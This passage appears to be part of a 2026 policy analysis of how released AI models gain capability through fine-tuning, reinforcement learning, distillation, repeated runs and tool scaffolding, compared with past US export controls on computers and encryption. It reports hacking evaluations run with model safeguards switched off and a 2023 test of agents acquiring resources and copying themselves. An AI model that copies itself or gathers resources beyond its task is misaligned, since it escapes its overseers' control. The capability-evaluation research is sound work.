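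Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used the method to train Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. In tests on participants left out of the training data, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 56 percent to about 64 percent. The new model also predicted choices better than the specialized mathematical models psychologists had built for these experiments.

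The training took about five days on a single A100 chip, which would cost about $240 at $2 an hour. Two techniques made this possible. The first, *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, which has 67 million entries, LoRA represents the change as the product of two thin tables, one of 8,192 by 8 and one of 8 by 8,192. Together these have 131,072 entries, or 0.2 percent as many. The second technique is to store the original weights at lower precision. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, too much for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but at 4 bits they take up only 35.

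Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) had already described both techniques in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, and expected such savings to let far more people fine-tune models. The psychology model supports that expectation for computation but not for data, because no one could have produced 10 million human choices for $240. A recipient who wants to add an ability this way needs a modest budget, ordinary programming skill and a good collection of examples, which may not exist for many dangerous tasks.

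### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

*Reinforcement learning* requires the recipient to supply problems and a program that checks the answers, but not worked examples. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

A common version gives each attempt a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

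Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and problems of suitable difficulty.

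DeepSeek trained the base version of its open-weight model V3 further, using reinforcement learning alone. The model's share of correct answers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The company reported in *Nature* in 2025 that this run had used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. That is roughly 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at the rental price the company assumed, which is less than 4 percent of what the original training run cost. DeepSeek was improving its own model, but anyone with the published weights, the chips and a comparable team could have tried the same.

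Smaller runs cost much less. In *DeepScaleR*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Its score on the same contest rose from 28.8 to 43.1 percent. The training took 3,800 A100 chip-hours and cost about $4,500. They kept the cost down by limiting the length of the model's reasoning at first and raising the limit in steps.

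Researchers disagree about whether such training creates an ability or only brings out one the model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than the untrained originals when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given a few hundred. The training seemed to have made the models more reliable without widening what they could do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other families of models gained little from random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the Qwen model must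 have had most of that ability before.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia disagreed with the general conclusion. In *ProRL*, they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that the DeepScaleR team had used, but for longer and on 136,000 problems that included code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. The two findings are compatible if short runs mostly improve reliability and long, varied ones can add new abilities.

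Before deciding whether to release a model, testers who run enough attempts can find an ability that shows up in one attempt out of a hundred, but no number of attempts on the original model will reveal an ability that appears only after months of training by someone else.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

*Distillation* is supervised fine-tuning on examples that a stronger model wrote. It removes the need to collect human examples, and the student model can learn from complete solutions to problems even when it fails every attempt at solving them itself.

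Chan and colleagues reported in 2023 that researchers disagreed about distillation. Some thought it was a cheap way to improve small models drastically. Others had found that student models copied the style of their teacher models without becoming more accurate. Experiments in 2025 showed that the first group was right about mathematical reasoning.

DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, then scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0 percent.

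A recipient can get a large gain from far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on them, and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. They trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on these for 26 minutes with 16 H100 chips, which is about 7 chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. On a test this small, a few lucky answers would change the score noticeably, but the model also improved by several points on a larger set of mathematics problems and on graduate-level science questions.

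The $14 does not include the work of choosing the examples, which affected the result. Training on a thousand examples picked at random from the same collection raised the AIME score to 36.7 percent, while a thousand picked only for variety left it at 26.7 percent, the score before training. The experiment took skill in selecting the examples, but the researchers published their 1,000, so the next person to do the training does not need that skill.

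### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A company can also build a commercial product this way. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, released a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published in January. Users found the name Kimi in a technical label almost immediately, and Cursor confirmed the model's origin. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorized arrangement, through the cloud company Fireworks AI.

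Cursor first continued the general training with a large amount of code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Composer 2 scored 61.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, compared with the 50.8 percent Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. On a test of repairing software in several programming languages, the two were nearly equal, with 73.7 for Composer 2 and 73.0 for Kimi K2.5. The companies ran their tests separately, so some of the gap on Terminal-Bench may come from the software around the models.

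Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. The figure of less than 1 percent from Davidson and colleagues may still describe the least computation needed for a useful change, but it no longer describes what a well-funded recipient will do. A developer who relied on it to estimate what capability a released model could reach would not have anticipated Cursor's model.

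### The upgrade rules applied to models

Judging the final configuration makes sense for a model, and sometimes someone can do it. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through its developer's training service, the developer has the finished model on its own computers and can test it before the customer uses it. The finished model has to be tested because no one can calculate its capability from the original model and the dataset, the way an exporter could add 0.70 and 0.50 to get 1.2 for a computer. In the *s1* experiment, three sets of 1,000 examples from the same source gave gains of 23, 10 and 0 points.

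With open weights, there is no application to judge, and the small model in the DeepScaleR experiment shows how quickly it becomes unclear who should apply. Alibaba trained the original, DeepSeek distilled R1 into it, and the DeepScaleR team added reinforcement learning, while Nvidia modified DeepSeek's version in a different way. Each group made its change on its own computers and published the result. Chan and colleagues doubted that anyone could test so many models, since serious testing is expensive and some developers may be anonymous. They also described people combining separately trained models, for example one trained on a language and one trained on a task, into a model that can do the task in that language. The developers of the two original models would have had no final configuration to declare, because the combined model did not exist when they did their training.

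Add-on boards have a close counterpart in the *adapter*, a small separate file produced by LoRA training that does nothing alone but adds an ability to one particular model. Just as officials controlled boards designed for large machines, a website that hosts models could refuse adapters designed for dangerous work, without knowing who will download them. But the person who trained the adapter can merge it into the full weights, send it privately or publish the training data instead. The recipient of a model can also make the adapter at home, whereas a buyer of computer boards needed a factory to make them.

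Datasets would be harder to control than adapters. A collection of laboratory records on dangerous pathogens has an obvious purpose, and its owner can withhold it. But most of what a recipient needs to improve a model's general reasoning is ordinary material, such as a set of forty thousand mathematics problems. Such material is closer to the mass-market processors that American officials had called uncontrollable.

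I would not expect much from an exemption by maximum configuration, because nobody knows a model's maximum.

A computer's slots and wiring limited how far it could be upgraded, and its manufacturer could print that limit in a catalog. A model's size also sets some limit on its ability, but other people's discoveries keep showing that the limit is higher than it seemed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored about 29 percent on the AIME at release. Others raised its score to 43 percent within weeks, and Nvidia got the same model to about 48 percent a few months later. An exemption for small models would therefore have to rely on a forecast of how far they could be improved, with a generous safety margin. The questions about machine-tool controllers are easier to apply to AI models. A developer can say before release whether it has deliberately weakened a model or left knowledge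 out of it, and how hard it would be for a recipient to restore the ability.

All the export rules depend on something crossing a border. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended this approach to the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The bureau announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. Even in force, the control would not have covered open weights, which recipients download once and then improve without receiving anything more from the developer. European regulators have tried counting the computation added by whoever modifies a model, which does not depend on a shipment, but the 26-minute run in *s1* would add very little to that count.

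Distillation from a hosted model is the exception, because the teacher model's answers must pass from its provider to the recipient. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A provider can notice traffic on that scale and close the accounts. It is much less likely to notice someone who asks for 1,000 well-chosen answers, and it cannot recall answers that someone has already published.

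## Combining many units: computer clusters and repeated model runs

A buyer who cannot get one computer above an export limit can buy many computers below it and connect them. In the 1990s researchers began to build such *clusters* from ordinary personal computers, a network switch and free software that let one program run on all the machines at once. Each computer in a cluster has its own memory, so a processor that needs data from another machine has to wait for it to arrive over the network.

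How much a cluster helps depends on how often its computers have to exchange data. An engineer who wants to compare 100 wing shapes can give one shape to each of 100 computers and finish in about a hundredth of the time, because no computer needs anything from the others. A weather forecast is harder to divide. The forecaster can cut the map into 100 squares, but each computer has to send the values along its borders to its neighbors after every few simulated minutes. Some calculations hardly gain from a cluster because every step needs the result of the one before.

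Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the best possible gain. If a share f of the work can run on n machines at once and the rest cannot, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

When 95 percent of the work can be split among machines, 10 machines are 6.9 times as fast as one, and 100 machines are only 16.8 times as fast. Adding more machines can never make the work more than 20 times as fast, because the other 5 percent takes as long as before.

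### Clusters of 70,000 MTOPS

In December 2000 GAO concluded that the US system for controlling computer exports was ineffective because it rated machines one at a time. The Commerce Department required a license for single computers above 28,000 MTOPS going to countries such as China, India and Russia. But the department's technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

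GAO printed a photograph of one such cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. Another Indian facility was advertising its own design for using commercial parts to link workstations. American officials had listed that facility as a buyer that might divert goods to weapons programs, so exporters needed a license to sell to it.

MTOPS ratings overstate the performance of clusters, as they do that of multiprocessor machines. Livermore estimated that a cluster performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel computers of the day. But linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their price, so a cluster was still good value for a laboratory that could not buy the better computer.

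Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A computer center has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between machines, disks and archives. Manufacturers sold software that automated this work for their own supercomputers, but the owner of a homemade cluster had to do it by hand. Livermore thought the manual work would hold back India and China less than the United States, because skilled labor was plentiful and cheap there.

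Some tasks also did not suit clusters. Advisers and a Defense Department official named calculations that could not run in parallel and battlefield uses that needed fast answers. A limit on single machines could still have worked for those tasks, but the president's August 2000 report to Congress, which justified the limit of 28,000, did not identify them. The report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that level. It discussed clusters but did not mention that they had already passed the new limit.

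### Twelve ideas for a better control

GAO collected 12 ideas for improving the system, none of which the government had thoroughly assessed. Several would only have changed how officials rated a single machine, for instance by counting its processors, running a standard test program on it or comparing it with a list of the 500 most powerful computers. Another would have rated each computer at its maximum configuration. Critics objected that buyers could still link such machines after delivery.

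Officials could also have controlled the switches and interface cards that connect computers. Government and industry experts told GAO that this would be extremely difficult because factories worldwide made such equipment and sold it cheaply. They thought only the most advanced products could be controlled, since those used proprietary designs and buyers depended on the manufacturer's support. The US control list does cover equipment specially designed to combine computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second, but it exempts ordinary network cards. In 2022, officials took a related approach by limiting the connection speed of AI chips, but they dropped that limit after a year.

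Software was no easier to control, because anyone could download the Linux operating system and some of the programs that clusters used. Remote monitoring of exported computers would have needed the buyer's cooperation and could not have revealed what a calculation was for.

The most promising idea came from the director of a Defense Department program that supplied researchers with supercomputers, who suggested controlling computers by how fast data moved between processor and memory. That would have singled out specialized supercomputers, which could solve the problems that clusters could not. Manufacturers sold only about 300 of these a year. BIS took a partial step in this direction in 2006, when it gave vector processors extra weight.

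GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to assess all the ideas. Commerce and Defense said they were already studying the matter but gave GAO no evidence of this when asked. In January 2001 the president raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, above the performance of any reported cluster, and proposed a new policy on the grounds that exports of computer hardware could no longer be controlled. GAO told Congress in March that the administration had not adequately assessed the alternatives. The administration was probably right about personal computers, but its conclusion did not follow for the few hundred machines that clusters could not replace.

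### Counting chips across data centers

The US mostly continued to rate products one at a time for export control until November 2026, when BIS set a limit of 12,000,000 TPP on the computing power a data center provides to Chinese-owned companies. Nvidia's H100 chip calculates as fast as the H200, so a data center could offer these customers 757 H100s without exceeding the limit.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats data centers as linked if they share resources over a network, balance work among themselves and copy data as a unified whole. An operator who runs the chips as one system therefore gains no advantage by spreading them over several buildings.

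The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data center imports chips for permitted customers and later starts to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned ones, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to those who took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

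This addresses clustering better than anything the government found in 2000. A dealer who sold personal computers did not know which ones would end up in a cluster, but a data center operator knows how many chips each customer uses. The operator may still be wrong about who owns the customer.

The limit restricts how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long the customer can use them. With 757 H100s, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in about five months instead of two, at the same efficiency.

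The definition of linked data centers also suits training better than running finished models. Chips that train a model together need a fast network between them, but a finished model can be run a thousand times on the same problem without any communication between the runs. A company could apparently rent chips in two unconnected data centers, do half of the runs in each, and stay under the limit in both.

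### Many attempts at one task

A model's output usually varies between runs because the software picks each word partly at random. A recipient can therefore give the model the same task many times and keep the best result, without changing the model.

Suppose a model solves a task in a single try with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one try succeeds:

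chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance in one try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula applies to a single task, so using a model's average score on a whole test can give misleading results. An average of 5 percent on 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 5 percent chance of solving each one, so 100 tries at each would solve nearly all of them. It could also mean that the model always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, so 100 tries at each would still solve only five. Most models fall between these cases, because the tries share the same weights and often fail for the same reason, such as a fact the model never learned.

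Running a weaker model more times may also fail to match a better model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a practice network called Zero Energy with stronger defenses than its earlier ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

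McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much repeated tries help. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models a fixed budget of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. They compared spending the whole budget on one long run with splitting it among ten short ones, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

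| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The results for Humanity's Last Exam show that the runs were far from independent. Extending a run from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points, so a short run of 500,000 tokens must have solved roughly 30 percent of the questions or more. Ten independent runs, each with a 30 percent chance on every question, would together have solved 97 percent, but the actual ten solved 60.6 percent.

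Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of them did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although that test had only 12 problems.

### Finding the right answer among many

Running a model many times is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within one run, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3 points overstate the gain for a user without the answer key, who would have to pick one answer, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found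 a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

An imperfect checker also limits the gain. Suppose a model gets a task right once in 100 tries, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Among 100 answers, it will accept the right one and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 17 percent of the time. More tries do not raise that percentage, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

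The danger from repeated tries therefore varies by field. A hacker attacking a copy of some software can usually see whether the attack has worked, and can try again at once. Someone designing a pathogen would have to test each design in a laboratory, which could take weeks. Hackers lose some of their advantage against a live network, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### Letting one run go on for longer

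A recipient can also spend the computation on one long run, which gives the model time to detect that an approach has failed and try another. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so testers use software that replaces the older parts of the run with a summary.

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of models released up to November 2025. They gave the models 10 to 50 times as much computation as testers normally did. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8 percent of the institute's hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further point took more tokens than the last. The runs still cost only about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

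The institute found a similar pattern in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill, whereas owners of the clusters of 2000 needed skilled staff to keep them working.

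Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The relationship was loose, and AISI has examined it only for hacking and programming.

Larger budgets do not help on every task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes models that gained almost nothing on hacking tasks when testers doubled the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, and one may have used its tokens without getting closer to a solution. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve performance in investigating security incidents. If that holds more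 widely, cheaper computation will help attackers more than defenders, but a single defensive test is weak evidence.

McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual budgets produced large gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but gains of about one point or less on the two programming tests. The usual budget for the programming tests was already millions of tokens, so most of the improvement had happened before the comparison began. AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens and reported that a tenfold increase produced a gain of about 25 percent on the same programming tests.

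### Several agents on one task

Copies of a model can also divide a task, with one planning the work, others each doing a part, and another putting the parts together. Amdahl's law limits the time this saves, as it does for computers. But dividing a task can also make success more likely.

If a program has ten parts that must all work, and a model gets each part right 90 percent of the time, one attempt at the whole program succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35 percent. With two complete attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 percent. If another copy of the model can test each part and trigger one retry when it finds a fault, each part succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole program 90 percent of the time. This also takes an average of only 1.1 tries per part, compared with 2 for two complete attempts.

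The improvement comes from checking the parts of the program, so a single copy of the model would achieve the same improvement if it worked through them in order and tested each one. The improvement disappears if faults only show up in the finished program. It also shrinks if the copies overlook the same mistakes, which is likely when they all have the same weights.

### Testing at one fixed budget

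*CT0* (2026) states that a hacking-test score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". The best result from many attempts is not comparable with the result of a single attempt, even for the same model.

AISI uses a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this budget understates what the models can do but keeps the results comparable. AISI reports the results as a *time horizon*, which is how long an expert would need for a task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models in its July 2026 analysis, the horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend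 was about 60 percent steeper.

A fixed token budget is useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether to release one. In an illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the developer had promised extra safeguards at 20 percent, the model would pass the 2-million-token test but exceed the limit as soon as a customer paid for longer runs.

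Testers can reduce this risk by raising the token budget until the score stops improving. But on AISI's hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still rising at 50 million tokens, so the highest measured scores on those tasks are only a lower bound on what the models can do.

Rare successes are harder to find than late ones. If a model solves a task in 1 percent of its runs, and the runs are independent, testers who make ten attempts will see no success about nine times out of ten. At $10 a run, a recipient with $2,000 could make 200 attempts and would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Testers also have to cover every task that worries them, while the recipient needs to succeed at only one. Making 200 attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's set would cost $142,000 per model.

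The developer of a hosted model can cap how many tokens a customer uses and test the model at that cap. For this to work, the developer has to add up the customer's runs across accounts, much as the November 2026 rule adds up chips across linked data centers. An open-weight model has no such cap, and as computation gets cheaper, the same $2,000 will buy the model's recipients more and longer runs.

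## Adding tools and software around a released model

In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of some software that contained no encryption, because it had an interface through which buyers could add encryption made by someone else. Officials treated the interface itself as a capability. An AI model raises a similar problem, because it can do much more once a recipient connects it to a browser, a programming language and a place to keep notes.

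### Keys of 40 bits

Encryption software scrambles a message with a *key*, a string of ones and zeros (bits) that the recipient needs to unscramble it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

The State Department classed most encryption software as munitions, which made it slow and difficult to export. A 1992 agreement with the software industry opened an easier route for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the number 40 as most likely a political compromise, with no analytical basis that its committee could find. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics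 computer to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The machine could test 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken 15 days.

To qualify for the easier route, a program could not let the user, or any other program, alter the encryption method or the range of keys after the sale. Officials also usually released only the compiled version of a program from the munitions list and kept the source code on it, because a programmer can modify source code much more easily.

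### Software with a socket

The State Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, controlled some products as munitions even though they could not encrypt anything themselves. One example is a word processor that can pass a document to any encryption module the buyer has installed. The regulations did not mention such products, but the agencies regarded their encryption capability as "latent rather than manifest", in the words of the National Research Council, and generally denied the license applications. They feared that American companies would export many programs with the same interface and that a foreign company would then sell one strong encryption module that worked with all of them.

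The rules now define an *open cryptographic interface*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as a mechanism designed to let a customer or someone else insert encryption "without the intervention, help or assistance of the manufacturer". The definition excludes interfaces that offer only a fixed set of encryption methods and key lengths. It also excludes general programming interfaces that accept all kinds of additions and have no encryption functions of their own. Without that second exclusion, the rule could have covered almost any operating system.

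An official could check for a socket before the sale without predicting which modules buyers would install or how powerful those modules would be. This made the rule easier to apply than one based on such predictions, but the rule also covered products whose buyers would never have added a module.

Some distributors responded by removing the parts of their software where encryption could be plugged in. Kerberos, a program that verifies the identity of people logging in to a network, could also keep their messages secret. Most sites that offered it deleted the encryption code and every instruction that called it. Kerberos needed the same code to verify users, so the export rules hampered a use that officials had meant to allow.

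Microsoft kept its interface for encryption modules, but Windows would load a module only if it carried Microsoft's digital signature. Microsoft signed a module only after its maker had promised to follow the export rules. In June 1995 the government gave Windows NT the easier treatment on these terms. The arrangement moved the burden from hundreds of application makers to a few module makers. But the National Research Council pointed out that it depended on a check that users could not easily bypass and on Microsoft keeping its signing key safe. Sun Microsystems had a similar system, and Oracle now publishes a guide with instructions for module makers to get export approval and then a certificate from Sun.

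### What survived the liberalization of 2000

By 2000 the Commerce Department had taken over regulating encryption exports. Its October rule, in the Federal Register (2000), let companies ship nearly all encryption products to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had filed a request for review. They could ship to private buyers in most other countries once the review was complete. Key length hardly mattered by then, and the department's *Encryption Policy Q&A* (2000) said that a company could lengthen a reviewed product's keys from 56 to 168 bits just by sending a letter about the change.

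Exporters could also sell products with an open interface to the favored countries, but they still needed a license to sell them elsewhere, except to subsidiaries of American companies. The government had therefore stopped limiting the strength of most encryption but still controlled open interfaces, probably because its new policy relied on reviewing products before sale. Such a review reveals little about a product if the buyer can add any encryption module to it later. Even so, a manufacturer could now sign a foreign company's module without government review of the module.

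The restriction is still in force. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required*, open-interface products need a license for every buyer outside the favored countries, while several other kinds of encryption product need one only for government buyers.

Companies have dropped some of their signature requirements for cryptographic modules. Microsoft's *Getting a CSP Signed (Windows Embedded CE 6.0)* (2016) credited the requirement with making Windows exportable. But Microsoft's *Authenticode Signing of Third-party Cryptographic Service Providers (CSPs)* announced the end of the company's signing service and noted that modules had needed no signature since Windows 8. Wetmore (2019), in *Signed JCE and providers jars*, explained that Oracle's commercial edition of Java required other companies' modules to be signed, but its free, open-source edition did not.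 Users could therefore avoid the requirement by downloading the open-source edition.

### How a model uses a tool

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website by itself. To give it a tool, a programmer adds the tool's name, its purpose and the details it requires to the model's input. To use the tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which contains the tool's name and those details in an agreed format. The surrounding software detects the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

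Scaffolding repeats this exchange in a loop. Suppose an office manager wants to know what 300 unpaid foreign invoices are worth in dollars today. The model alone can't access the invoices, has no exchange rates from after its training data ends, and may make mistakes when adding 300 numbers.

With scaffolding, the model first writes a plan to read the invoices, look up the exchange rates, convert the amounts and add them up. It calls a tool to open the first 20 invoices and saves their amounts in a notes file, because all 300 invoices won't fit in its input. After the last batch, it searches the web for the day's rates and writes a short program to do the arithmetic. The program crashes because one supplier used a comma as the decimal point. The scaffolding adds the error message to the model's input, and the model corrects the program and runs it again. The loop ends when the model gives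 an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The weights are the same in both cases. Search supplied current information, the code runner did exact arithmetic, and the notes made up for the limited input. But no tool could have chosen each step or interpreted the error message for the model.

Scaffolding is also called a *harness*, and its details can determine whether a task succeeds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that the harness's programmer decides what goes into the model's input, how to read the tool calls, when to retry or summarize, and when to stop.

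Davidson and colleagues describe two projects from 2023 that show what models with tools could and could not do at the time. One group connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Given a single instruction, such as to synthesize ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the code for the robot. Another group tested whether models with tools could acquire resources and copy themselves. Its agents could find a password in a file system but could not create a Bitcoin wallet.

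### Measuring the gain in training compute

A tool might raise one test score by ten points and a prompt might raise another by five, and nobody can tell from these numbers which helped more. The compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues proposed was the first systematic way to compare such results:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the model. C′ is the computation needed to train a model in the same family that reaches the enhanced model's score without the enhancement.

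Toolformer, a model from 2023, shows how this works. Its makers started with a model that had taken about 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train. They fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It then beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates:

(3.1 × 10^23) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 21

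Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, so the true gain was higher than this ratio, and Davidson and colleagues recorded it as more than 20. Fine-tuning used only about 0.1 percent as much computation as the original training. But Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translation system, so the gain there was 1.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

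| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | About 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting a model to reason step by step | About 9 on some tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores and compares possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
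| Choosing a solution | A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

### Why the estimates are uncertain

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from other people's published results. Where they could, they found a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, as with Toolformer, and used the ratio between the two as a minimum. Otherwise they assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute raises a score by the same number of points. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 after roughly ten times as much training. An agent called LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, so they estimated its gain at 10^(39/15), or about 400. They called this result very uncertain,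 and a trend based on two points is weak evidence. The same assumption gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of mathematical fine-tuning and majority voting, which cannot be taken literally.

Some of the larger models used for comparison had also received too little training for their size. Better-trained ones would have been harder to match, so the gains would have been smaller. The gain from step-by-step reasoning fell considerably when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with newer models. Researchers may also prefer to publish results from the tests on which their methods do best.

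The measure works worst for scaffolding. No amount of training would let a model without internet access find today's exchange rate, so C′ does not exist for the invoice task. Davidson and colleagues could calculate a gain from scaffolding only for tasks that a plain model can also attempt, such as short programming problems. Their main finding, that most gains were above 5, therefore rests almost entirely on the other four kinds of enhancement and is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Multiplying the gains is also unreliable. Two enhancements with a gain of 5 each would give 25 only if neither made the other less useful, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that enhancements often make each other less useful.

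### The same model in different scaffolds

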